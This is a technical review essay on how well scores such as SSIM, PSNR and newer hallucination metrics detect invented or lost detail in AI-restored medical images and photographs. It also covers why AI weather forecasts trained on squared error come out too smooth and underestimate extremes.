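In 2018 New York University's medical school and Facebook AI Research released raw data from clinical knee scans so that outside groups could train and compare reconstruction programs. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition they held the following year. The organisers deleted lines of raw data from complete scans to imitate faster scans, and kept the complete versions as references. Two tracks used data from several receiver coils, one at fourfold and the other at eightfold acceleration. Data from different coils partly overlap, which makes up for some of the missing lines. A third track used simplified single-coil data at fourfold acceleration. Seven radiologists ranked the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track by overall image quality.

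One knee in the fourfold track had a subtle subchondral osteophyte, a small bony outgrowth beneath the cartilage. It was visible in the complete scan but missing from all four finalists' images. In the eightfold track, a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, disappeared in the same way. The average SSIM of the multi-coil entries fell only from 0.924 at fourfold to 0.895 at eightfold. The organisers had included eightfold acceleration to see how programs fail and had not expected clinically acceptable images from it, so the missing osteophyte at fourfold is the more worrying result.

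In *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues consider two explanations for such losses. Deleting lines may remove the evidence of a small abnormality, or it may only weaken the evidence, which the network then fails to use because such abnormalities were rare in training. They searched for small artificial features that a network failed to reconstruct, then trained the network with extra weight on those features. A separate classifier then missed fewer real knee abnormalities in the reconstructed images. This suggests that better training can prevent some of the losses, although it cannot recover anything the scanner did not measure.

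The 2020 competition used brain scans. Its organisers changed the radiologists' task, asking six of them to rank images from three finalists per track by how well they showed the disease, with the complete scan as a reference (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021, *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*). A new transfer track took programs trained on data from Siemens scanners and tested them on fourfold-accelerated data from GE and Philips scanners.

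In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave the best rank to the finalist with the highest SSIM, and the result for PSNR was similar. In the transfer track, the finalists' SSIM scores were clearly separated at 0.940, 0.930 and 0.913, and the radiologists ranked all three in the same order. They also agreed with one another far more in that track, with a coefficient of concordance (1 is complete agreement) of 0.78, compared with 0.46 and 0.39 in the fourfold and eightfold tracks. In those two tracks, the SSIM scores of the second and third finalists differed by only 0.001 or 0.002, and the radiologists reversed their order.

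A clear lead in SSIM was good evidence that one program was better than another, but much weaker evidence that the better program was good enough. The radiologists saw only the entries selected by their SSIM scores, and a ranking has a winner even if every image is poor. Several radiologists said that none of the images in the eightfold and transfer tracks would be acceptable.

Some reconstruction programs also added false detail. One added a blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples nearby. Another drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false groove or vessel to the surface of the brain. Some programs made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. According to Muckley and colleagues, these images had high SSIM scores. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Brain Reconstruction Challenge*, Riemenschneider, Muckley and colleagues report that false details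 resembling anatomy appeared to a small degree in every track.

One team also lost about 0.3 points on SSIM for a harmless difference. It set the air around the head to nearly zero, while the reference images contained noise there. A participant in the 2019 competition had instead trained a separate model to put background noise back into the images.

### Testing whether the lesion can still be found

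In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) made five damaged versions of an MRI scan, including one with changed brightness, one with added noise and one with a hole cut into the image. They adjusted the damage so that every version had the same PSNR. Two other image quality metrics, SSIM and LPIPS, did not single out the hole either, although it was the only change that completely removed part of the anatomy.

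A task-based test avoids this problem by asking whether somebody can still do the intended job with the image. Its designer has to specify the task, the observer and the set of images. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, list the usual forms:

- In a forced-choice experiment, an observer sees two or more images and picks the one that contains a lesion.
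- In a multireader multicase study, several radiologists read the same large set of cases, so that the result does not depend on one reader or a few patients.
- A model observer is a program that does the detection task in place of a person.

Researchers applied a test of the third kind to prostate scans from 1,535 patients at three Dutch hospitals. They removed frequencies from the finished images to simulate faster scans and trained one network to restore the images, with SSIM as its training goal. A second network, trained on complete scans, then looked for lesions that radiologists had marked as likely cancers. The researchers measured detection as the area under the curve of the share of lesions found against false alarms per patient, between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms. A perfect detector would score 2.4 if the false-alarm axis is linear.

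| Scan | SSIM | Area under the detection curve |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | reference | 1.58 |
| Fourfold, simple reconstruction | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, learned reconstruction | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, simple reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, learned reconstruction | 0.67 | 1.12 |

At fourfold acceleration, the network clearly improved SSIM but recovered only 0.04 of the 0.29 points that detection had lost, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). When the researchers counted patients instead of lesions, the detector still identified 84% of those with a likely cancer. But it correctly classified only 54% of the others as not having one, down from 75% on complete scans, so using the accelerated images would have led to further tests for more men without a likely cancer.

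The detector had never seen reconstructed images in training, so part of the drop may come from their unfamiliar texture. The researchers did not retrain it because radiologists do not retrain for every new scanning technique, and because a retrained detector might learn to accept the reconstruction's errors as normal. They also had one radiologist compare complete and accelerated scans in 30 cases. At fourfold acceleration, the radiologist and the detector barely agreed on which cases had changed (Cohen's kappa was 0.2, where 0 is chance, and the confidence interval included 0). The reconstruction network also worked without raw data from several coils, unlike the fastMRI finalists. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SSIM can rise without a matching gain in detection, but it does not show how many cancers a hospital would miss with a commercial product.

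Task-based tests are also limited, as Kc and colleagues point out, because their results apply only to the chosen task, while invented structures vary and are hard to predict. A program that preserves prostate lesions might still add a false vessel elsewhere.

### Small changes that trigger invented structures

Buğday and colleagues looked for such failures in two widely used networks, UNet and VarNet, that other researchers had trained on fastMRI data. For each scan, they searched for a tiny change to the raw measurements that would make the network draw a short white line in the middle of the image and leave the rest unchanged. They limited the change to at most 0.000001 in any measurement and refined it over 150 rounds, each time moving it in the direction that brought the output closer to the target.

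Before reconstruction, the changed and unchanged scans were practically identical, with an average SSIM of 1.00 and a PSNR above 50 dB. After reconstruction by UNet, the average SSIM between them fell to 0.82 for multi-coil knee scans and 0.68 for brain scans. VarNet's averages were higher, at 0.93 for knee scans and 0.98 for brain scans. Many of the images also showed believable distortions well away from the line, such as brain grooves that did not exist and knee joints with a different shape.

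The metrics reflected the damage here because Buğday and colleagues could compare each image with a clean reconstruction of the same scan. A hospital has only the one scan and no clean reconstruction. To imitate that situation, the team reconstructed each scan a second time with total variation, an older method without a neural network, and measured how much the two images differed. These differences overlapped almost completely for changed and unchanged scans, so no threshold could reliably separate the two groups.

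The experiment by Buğday and colleagues shows that an image can contain an invented structure without standing out on PSNR or SSIM when no true reference exists. They also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause similar errors, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because it searched for the worst possible change, and random noise may hardly ever produce the patterns such a search finds. They acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether networks are less stable than older methods.

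### Comparing a restored image with its reference in small patches

Kc and colleagues developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a test for laboratory use, where a reference image exists. They based it on the observation that invented or lost details are usually small, so a score for the whole image dilutes them. These details also tend to show up at middle frequencies. Two versions of an image nearly always agree at low frequencies, which carry the coarse shapes, and noise makes them differ at the highest frequencies anyway.

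The method works as follows:

1. Cut the restored image and the reference into matching patches, for example 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Split each patch into spatial frequencies and group these into rings, from coarse to fine.
3. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree.
4. Find the frequency at which this agreement first drops below a set level, such as 0.5 for CT or 0.75 for MRI.
5. Flag the patch if the drop comes at or before a cut-off frequency.
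6. Repeat for every patch in every image.

The agreement in ring $q$ is

$$\text{FRC}(q)=\frac{\sum_{k\in q}\hat f_1(k)\,\hat f_2^{*}(k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\in q}|\hat f_1(k)|^2\,\sum_{k\in q}|\hat f_2(k)|^2}}$$

where $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the frequency components of the two patches and the star marks the complex conjugate. To set the cut-off, a developer takes patches with known errors, notes where the agreement drops in each, and places the cut-off just above the highest of these frequencies.

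For CT, the team found the known errors by eye after consulting a medical officer. For MRI, they used a method by Bhadra and colleagues that uses the null space to separate the part of an image that the measurements determine from the part that the software had to supply, then maps the errors in the second part. In the two-pixel example, a reconstruction of (5, 5) when the truth is (7, 3) has an error of (−2, 2), which lies entirely in the null space. The map requires a full mathematical description of the scanner, which developers often lack, and a decomposition of $A$ that can exceed a computer's memory.

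| Images | Method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, enlarged fourfold | SRGAN | 36.74 | 0.945 | 3.7% |
| CT, enlarged fourfold | SR-WGAN | 39.93 | 0.970 | 4.2% |
| MRI, complete | No learning | 30.54 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| MRI, twofold | No learning | 29.23 | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| MRI, threefold | No learning | 27.67 | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| MRI, threefold | U-Net | 28.18 | 0.93 | 21.9% |
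| MRI, threefold | Total variation | 28.13 | 0.93 | 21.4% |

SRGAN and SR-WGAN are networks that sharpen low-resolution CT images. SR-WGAN had better PSNR and SSIM, but sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues present this as evidence that the usual scores miss invented detail, though they concede that the extra flags may be false alarms. For MRI, PSNR and sFRC rank the methods in almost the same order, so the main advantage of sFRC there is that it locates possible errors. The flagged patches included lost grooves and thickened grey matter in the brain, and a reviewer can check each one. Total variation did about as badly as U-Net, so neural networks are not the only methods that make such errors.

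The evidence is still limited. All the CT images in the table came from one patient, as did the images used for tuning, and the MRI results cover only four images. The test missed some visible errors, and nobody has yet measured its false alarm rate with a panel of radiologists. Because the test needs a complete scan for comparison, developers can use it before release, but radiologists cannot use it to check a current patient's images.

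### A CT ranking that did not survive noise

A developer's laboratory data may also be cleaner than the data in a hospital. Maier and colleagues tested how much this matters with 26 methods for CT reconstruction, which an AI coding agent implemented and tuned under human supervision. They scored each method by how much of the error of filtered back-projection, the standard simple method, it removed:

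$$hr=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{FBP}}}\right)$$

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. A score of 1 means a perfect image, and 0 means no improvement over the simple method. The test images were 200 synthetic breast scans from a public challenge, with X-rays from only 128 directions and no noise. The team then added mild noise, about 1–2% where the X-rays passed through the most tissue, and reran the same trained programs. They then retrained the programs on noisy data.

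| Method | No noise | Noise added | Retrained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised dual-domain denoiser | 0.895 | 0.000 | 0.958 |
| ITNet | 0.893 | 0.578 | 0.938 |
| Learned primal-dual | 0.723 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Bilateral filter, designed by hand | 0.276 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

The best method on clean data fell to the bottom of the ranking on noisy data, and none of the top five stayed in the top five. The rank correlation was 0.04, so the clean ranking was practically useless for predicting the noisy one. Some scores rose because noise made the simple method much worse, which increased other methods' gains relative to it, so the higher scores do not mean that noise improved the images.

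Maier and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the methods work. The denoiser whose performance collapsed had been trained to clean up noise-free reconstructions and did not use the scanner's measurements when it ran. Learned primal-dual repeatedly compared its reconstruction with those measurements. Such repeated comparison gives a method some protection when the input changes, although it cannot recover what lies in the null space. The hand-designed filter was robust because it had never been fitted to noise-free data.

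Retraining partly restored the order, raising the rank correlation with the clean list to 0.61 and returning the original winner to first place. The collapse was therefore mostly due to a mismatch between training and use, which a developer can repair if they know about it. But noise is an easy case, and Maier and colleagues list scattered X-rays, unusual anatomy and new diseases as changes that a developer may not anticipate. Their test covered one noise level on synthetic breasts, and it measured pixel error, not whether anyone could find a tumour.

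### Regulation and evidence from clinical use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reconstruction software as a medical device. Most imaging products go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Because this is a comparison with an earlier product, a hospital cannot learn from clearance alone how often the software removes a real lesion or adds a false one. Kc and colleagues, who work at the FDA's device centre, write that authorisations for AI-based reconstruction and image-processing software have risen by about 25% a year since 2018.

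Kc and colleagues also reviewed the three kinds of test available for such products: image scores, task-based tests and bench tests. Bench tests, which were designed with older, linear methods in mind, measure sharpness and noise on phantoms, test objects with simple shapes. They conclude that none of the three kinds is designed to find invented detail, and they offer sFRC as an additional bench test. They state that their article does not represent FDA policy, so it does not impose a requirement on manufacturers.

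The best support for the products comes from knee scans. Calivá and colleagues cite a retrospective study by Recht and colleagues (2020), which suggested that radiologists can use learned reconstructions at up to fourfold acceleration interchangeably with conventional images. Muckley and colleagues treat the result as clinical validation at that speed. The study also found cases in which clinically relevant features led to differing opinions, and it provides little evidence about eightfold scans, other organs or scanners not seen in training.

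Much of the research also relies on complete scans from which researchers later deleted lines of data. In a scan accelerated from the start, the signal may fade differently while the machine collects the lines. Muckley and colleagues therefore recommend repeating their tests on such scans before anyone uses the methods on patients.

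## Scores built to detect invented detail in restored images

The usual scores can miss invented detail, so researchers have built scores that measure it directly. Much of this work concerns super-resolution, in which a program enlarges a small picture and fills in missing detail. A notorious example is PULSE, which researchers at Duke University published in 2020. It turns a face of a few hundred pixels into a sharp portrait by searching the outputs of a face generator for one that matches the small picture when shrunk. Many faces match the same small picture, so the portrait usually shows somebody else. In the best-known case, PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man.

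Comparing the portrait with the input would not reveal the error, because PULSE had already made the two match. Most of the proposed scores, including the sFRC test of Kc and colleagues, therefore need the original image, so they work only in the laboratory.

### Comparing reconstructions with noisy originals

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, deal with diffusion models that clean up noisy medical and scientific images. Such a model gives a slightly different result on each run. Their index compares these results with the true image plus ordinary noise, which they count as free of hallucination because no learned program has touched it:

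1. Simulate many noisy measurements of a true image.
2. Run the model on each one, stopping partway so that some noise remains.
3. Add the amount of noise expected at that stage to the true image.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of images are.

The last step uses the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{p(\hat{x})\,q(\hat{x})}\,d\hat{x}}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the reconstructions and $q$ that of the noisy true images. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In practice, the team fits a Gaussian to each set.

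They tested the index on 1,000 electron microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 simulated measurements of each at five noise levels. Cleaner measurements lowered both the index and the mean squared error. More denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index, and the team concluded that a model hallucinates more when it removes noise more aggressively.

Part of this result is built into the formula. For a single pixel where both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the index is

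$$H=\sqrt{1-e^{-\delta^2/(8\sigma^2)}}$$

An error of one grey level gives a score of 0.34 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.93 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. The second score is higher because there is less noise around the error.

The index is always 1 when an image has no noise left. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the value is accurate, since none of the remaining variation is noise. But the index therefore cannot rank programs that produce noise-free images, which most users want. The experiment also had no human raters and compared the index only with squared error (in effect, PSNR), not with SSIM or LPIPS.

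### A language model as the judge

Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, to score hallucinations in enlarged images. The model receives the small input, the enlarged output and the original, and rates the output from 1 (severe hallucinations, such as invented objects or distorted faces) to 5 (none), with a short explanation. Its instructions exclude blur and missing detail from the rating.

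Eleven people rated 276 outputs, made by three diffusion models from 92 scenes. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.54. GPT-4o's ratings differed from that average about as much as individual raters' did, and they barely changed over six runs. On a larger set of 12,000 outputs without human ratings, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with squared error, 0.22 with SSIM and 0.17 with LPIPS. These low correlations show that GPT-4o's ratings measure something different from the other three metrics, but not that the ratings are accurate.

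Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) provided better evidence in *VHA*. They had 200 people rate 540 outputs from six programs, with about 20 ratings per output, and gave the same instructions to a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human averages. The usual metrics had lower correlations, at 0.16 for PSNR, 0.08 for LPIPS and 0.01 for SSIM. The approach therefore also worked with a different model, different pictures and different raters.

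Ryou and colleagues did better still with VHA, a score based on questions, which reached a correlation of 0.62 but takes 101 seconds per pair of images. The language model writes questions about details in the original, each with a short answer, then calculates how probable that answer is given the original and given the output. A drop in probability suggests that the output has lost or changed the detail. To catch additions, the model also writes questions about the output and checks them against the original in the same way.

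A good rating from GPT-4o is limited evidence of faithfulness. Bicubic enlargement, a simple formula that produces a blur, got the highest average in the main test, 4.67, while the diffusion model SeeSR got 2.99. This follows from the instructions, since a blur adds no invented detail, but the SCLIC labels for compressed images showed that omissions can mislead too. Ren and colleagues also count a departure from the original as a hallucination only to the extent that a person would recognise it as anomalous, so a natural-looking face of the wrong person might still be rated well.

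### Making false structures on purpose

To test a detector, researchers need images in which they know where the errors are. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, first had two experts mark the invented regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.30, below the 0.60 that the team cites as the accepted minimum. The SCLIC labellers also had trouble agreeing, and the *HalluGen* experts had to agree on where each error was as well.

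So Kim and colleagues built a program, HalluGen, that puts false structures into brain scans at known places. It starts from a diffusion model that, like many learned MRI methods, repeatedly corrects its image $\hat{x}$ to reduce the mismatch $\lVert y-\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})\rVert^2$ between the measurement $y$ and a degraded copy of the image, $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$. HalluGen chooses up to three small patches and changes the correction there in one of two ways:

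- For an **intrinsic** hallucination, it increases the mismatch inside the patch, so the false structure contradicts the measurement.
- For an **extrinsic** hallucination, it keeps the match but pushes the patch away from the true image, both in its pixels and in the features that a neural network extracts from it. The wrong faces from PULSE are of this kind.

The model's ordinary denoising keeps the patch looking like brain tissue. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from normal reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time. Yet inside the patches, the overlap between the tissue types in the image and in the true scan fell from 0.86 to 0.36. The dataset has 4,350 images: a normal reconstruction, an intrinsic version and an extrinsic version of each of 1,450 brain slices.

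Kim and colleagues also show examples from brain tumour scans and photographs of industrial parts in which PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all preferred a reconstruction with invented content to a slightly blurred but correct image. They blame averaging for much of the problem, and their own score, SHAFE, replaces it:

1. Filter out the finest detail from the output and the original.
2. Calculate the distance $\delta_i$ between their network features in each patch $i$, much as LPIPS does at each position.
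3. Combine the distances with weights that favour the worst patches.

$$\text{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

The worst patches count more as $\tau$ gets smaller. Suppose an image has 100 patches, each with a distance of 0.02, and a false structure raises one of them to 0.12. The plain average rises from 0.020 to 0.021, while SHAFE with $\tau$ = 0.01 rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

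The table shows how well each score separates images with hallucinations from those without. Each value is the chance that the score ranks a random image with a hallucination as worse than a random one without. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower value means the score tends to rank images with hallucinations as better. The last column is based on 300 hand-labelled outputs of ordinary restoration networks.

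| Score | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

SHAFE's features come from the networks ResNet-50, MedSAM and DINOv3. On a smaller set, the ResNet-50 version fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when the team removed the filter and the weighting, so SHAFE's advantage comes mostly from how it combines the features.

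### Do artificial errors resemble natural ones?

In the table, the ResNet-50 version was the best at finding intrinsic hallucinations but did no better than PSNR on real outputs. The DINOv3 version was the weakest of the three on intrinsic hallucinations but the best on real outputs. A developer who chose between these two using only the artificial intrinsic errors would have picked the one that did worse on real outputs.

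The artificial test also suits SHAFE because HalluGen makes extrinsic errors partly by pushing a patch's features away from the true ones, and SHAFE measures distances between features. The scans all come from healthy adults, so the dataset cannot show whether any score would detect a missing tumour.

The best reply to these doubts is a second experiment, in which Kim and colleagues trained a small network on HalluGen images alone. The network takes the measurement and the reconstruction as input, but not the original, so in principle a hospital could use something like it on a current patient. It scored 0.91 on intrinsic errors, 0.77 on extrinsic ones and 0.73 on the real outputs. The last score is well above chance, so the artificial errors must have something in common with natural ones. This evidence still depends on human labels, which HalluGen was meant to make unnecessary, although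 deciding whether an image contains an error is easier than marking where it is.

Even the better results would mean many false alarms. At its best threshold, SHAFE with DINOv3 missed 30% of the images with hallucinations and flagged 26% of those without. If 20 scans in 1,000 contained an invented structure, it would catch 14 and also flag about 255 sound scans. The score could help a developer decide which images to inspect first, but a pass alone would not show that a scan is safe to rely on.

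### What people see in restored photographs

Human ratings of real outputs avoid the problem of artificial errors. The largest recent study, by Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. They ran 20 programs on 354 damaged or low-quality pictures, and 56 people scored the 7,080 results on four scales:

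- **Detail**, from −3 (far too little) to +3 (far too much).
- **Sharpness**, from −3 (blurred) to +3 (over-sharpened).
- **Semantic correctness**, from 0 (the object is missing or unrecognisable) to 4 (fully natural and consistent).
- **Overall quality**, from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (fully satisfactory).

Too little detail is still more common than too much, and most results scored between −2 and −1. Older programs, including those trained mainly for high PSNR, never added too much. Diffusion models came closer to the right amount and got the highest overall scores in nearly every category, but they sometimes added too much, giving skin coarse wrinkles or filling a street with extra railings. Most programs did well on animal fur and cartoons. For small faces, crowds, hands and text, most results were below the acceptable level, and diffusion models could fail as badly as the others.

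The best settings for a program also depend on the subject. Changing the settings of one diffusion model, DiffBIR, raised its average overall score for hands and feet from 2.59 to 2.82 but lowered it for aerial views from 2.40 to 1.80.

Six existing scores that don't need the original image had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.41 with the overall ratings. Yin and colleagues trained a new score on 90% of their data. On the remaining 10%, its rank correlation was 0.66 with the overall ratings and 0.59 with the ratings for semantic correctness alone. The training and test data came from the same 20 programs, so the score could be less accurate on a new program with unfamiliar faults.

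The ratings also miss some errors. Of the 354 pictures, 207, including old photographs and surveillance footage, were already degraded when the team collected them. A rater can see that a restored face is deformed, but without a clean original nobody can tell that a well-formed face belongs to someone else. Adding raters averages out their random disagreements but does not help with an error that none of them can see.

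### Training on the score

A developer with a useful score will want to train on it, and there is some evidence that this helps. Because GPT-4o is expensive to run and its written ratings are hard to use directly in training, Ren and colleagues rewarded programs for a stand-in:

$$r=\cos\big(g(\hat{x}),g(x)\big)+\lambda\cos\big(M(\hat{x}),M(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a feature extractor such as DINOv2, and $M$ is the MUSIQ score, which rates how good a picture looks. Distances between DINOv2 features had tracked GPT-4o's ratings better than most metrics had. After 200 training steps with this reward, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 2.99 to 3.85 for SeeSR and from 2.54 to 3.74 for PASD, another diffusion model. LPIPS and MUSIQ improved for both, while PSNR fell slightly. GPT-4o's ratings are a fairer check than the reward itself because GPT-4o was not part of the reward.

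Other versions of the reward failed in opposite ways. With only the last layer of DINOv2 and no MUSIQ term, SeeSR's GPT-4o rating reached 4.25, but its MUSIQ score dropped from 68.7 to 31.7 because the program had learned to blur. When the team replaced the DINOv2 features with squared error and kept MUSIQ, one setting lowered the GPT-4o rating to 1.61 but raised MUSIQ to 75.0, the highest value in the comparison, so a developer who checked only MUSIQ would have judged it the best version.

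Ryou and colleagues found a smaller gap. They trained a small network, VHA+, to predict VHA in 17 milliseconds instead of 101 seconds. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.66, slightly higher than VHA's. They then used VHA+ and MUSIQ to retrain a super-resolution program called VOSR. On one set of photographs, the hallucination score from VHA+ fell by 0.29, but the score from VHA fell by only 0.07. On a second set, the scores fell by 0.33 and 0.04. Most of the apparent gain was therefore specific to VHA+, which had been used in the retraining.

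VOSR improved on every other reported metric, and in one example it restored an 8 that it had previously distorted. Training on such a score probably reduces invented detail, but by much less than the score indicates. Ren and colleagues concede that their method reduces only hallucinations that look implausible, and that plausible ones may remain. Both teams judged the retrained programs by automatic scores and sample pictures. Asking a new group of people to rate the retrained programs' outputs, with the originals beside them, would be a stronger test.

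## Weather forecasts that score well by being too smooth

Weather forecasts are easy to score because a weather service learns within days how good its forecast was, whereas a hospital never sees the complete version of an accelerated scan. Developers have trained weather models on decades of past weather to optimize a score directly, usually mean squared error. Since 2023, several of these models have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on average error up to ten days ahead. However, their maps are too smooth and often show storms as weaker than they really are.

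### The double penalty

If a storm raises the wind by 20 m/s in one cell of a map, and a forecast puts the same storm one cell too far east, the squared error is 20² in the cell the storm hit and 20² in the cell where it was forecast, or 800 in total. A forecast with no storm has an error of only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It has long made physics-based models harder to compare, because a model with a finer grid produces more small storms and so has more chances to misplace one.

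The double penalty also affects what a learned model forecasts. If the storm is equally likely to strike either cell, a forecast that places it in one cell has an error of either 0 or 800, for an expected error of 400. A forecast of 10 m/s in both cells has an error of 200 wherever the storm goes. Training on squared error therefore favours a wide, weak storm, which is the conditional mean of the two possibilities and matches neither of them.

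Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much variability the best-scoring forecast loses. Let $Y$ be the true departure from normal, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the forecast $X$ also have a mean of 0, with standard deviation $s$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Multiplying out the square gives the forecast's variance, $s^2$, plus the truth's variance, 1, minus twice their covariance, $s\rho$:

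$$\text{expected squared error}=s^2+1-2s\rho=(s-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$$

The last form is smallest at $s=\rho$, so unless the forecast is perfect, a forecast that varies less than the weather scores best.

With a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring forecast has 60% of the true variability and an expected error of 0.64. A forecast with full variability has an error of 0.80, and one that always gives the normal value has an error of 1. The first two can contain exactly the same information, because multiplying a forecast by a constant does not change its correlation. The smoothed forecast even scores better than a more skillful forecast with full variability and a correlation of 0.65, which has an error of 0.70.

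The same formula applies at every scale, because a weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths and its squared error is the sum of the squared errors at each wavelength. A model trained on squared error keeps continent-wide patterns at nearly full strength because they stay predictable for days, and it fades out smaller features, which become unpredictable sooner.

Subich and colleagues observed this in GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts six hours ahead and then uses its own output as input for the next six. They tracked waves about 400 km long during the training of a coarse version of the model. The strength of these waves quickly settled close to their correlation with the truth, and the two then changed together. When training moved on to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the waves became weaker the further ahead the forecast went.

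### A loss that stops rewarding weak forecasts

The formula also suggests a remedy. For a single wavelength, the squared error can be written as

$$s^2+1-2s\rho=(s-1)^2+2s(1-\rho)$$

The first term penalises the wrong strength and the second penalises poor correlation. The second term contains $s$, so a model can reduce that penalty by weakening its forecast. Subich and colleagues replace this $s$ with the larger of $s^2$ and 1. Below full strength, the second term is then constant and weakening the forecast gains nothing. With a correlation of 0.6, the new loss is 0.96 at 60% strength and 0.80 at full strength, which is its minimum. Over a whole map, the loss is

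$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\left(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\right)^2+2\max\big(P_k(x),P_k(y)\big)\big(1-\text{Coh}_k\big)$$

where $P_k$ is the energy of the forecast $x$ or the truth $y$ at wavelength band $k$, and $\text{Coh}_k$ is the correlation between them in that band.

The team trained the public version of GraphCast further with this loss. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. They report that the effective resolution, the finest scale at which the model behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

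The two figures are based on different criteria. The first, 1,250 km, is the wavelength by which the original model's five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of the true energy. The retrained model does not lose energy this way, so the team used the wavelength at which its long forecasts start to show too much energy, about 160 km. The improvement is large, but "eight times finer" would overstate how precisely anyone has measured it.

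Tropical cyclones provide a more practical test. In forecasts for the summer of 2022, the original model's storms were too weak, and increasingly so at longer range. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in the European Centre's analysis, which are somewhat weaker than observed. The two versions located the storms equally well. Five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but only the retrained version forecast it as a severe storm.

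A model could also pass a test of strength by adding noise. To check for this, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. With the new loss, the range of forecasts matched the actual weather better, while the error of their average barely changed, so the added detail was not just noise. Still, the loss rewards realistic small-scale weather even where nobody can predict it, so some of the restored detail in a long forecast is bound to be invented, such as a believable storm in the wrong place.

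### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

Smoothing matters most for rare, severe weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on events outside the range of past weather. The learned models were GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, which a team in Shanghai developed.

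The records came from ERA5, the Centre's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, the team found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond these values. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events.

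Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underpredicted heat and wind records, but much less.

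Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected newer probabilistic models to share it. In KIT's press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advised against relying on AI alone for high-risk uses. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti, an outside researcher, who called the tested models an "older generation". Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study, agreed that the newer ones needed testing.

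### Why scoring only extreme outcomes misleads

Two teams replied in October 2026. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison mixed two kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error estimates the mean of all possible outcomes, while HRES is a single physical run without averaging over outcomes.

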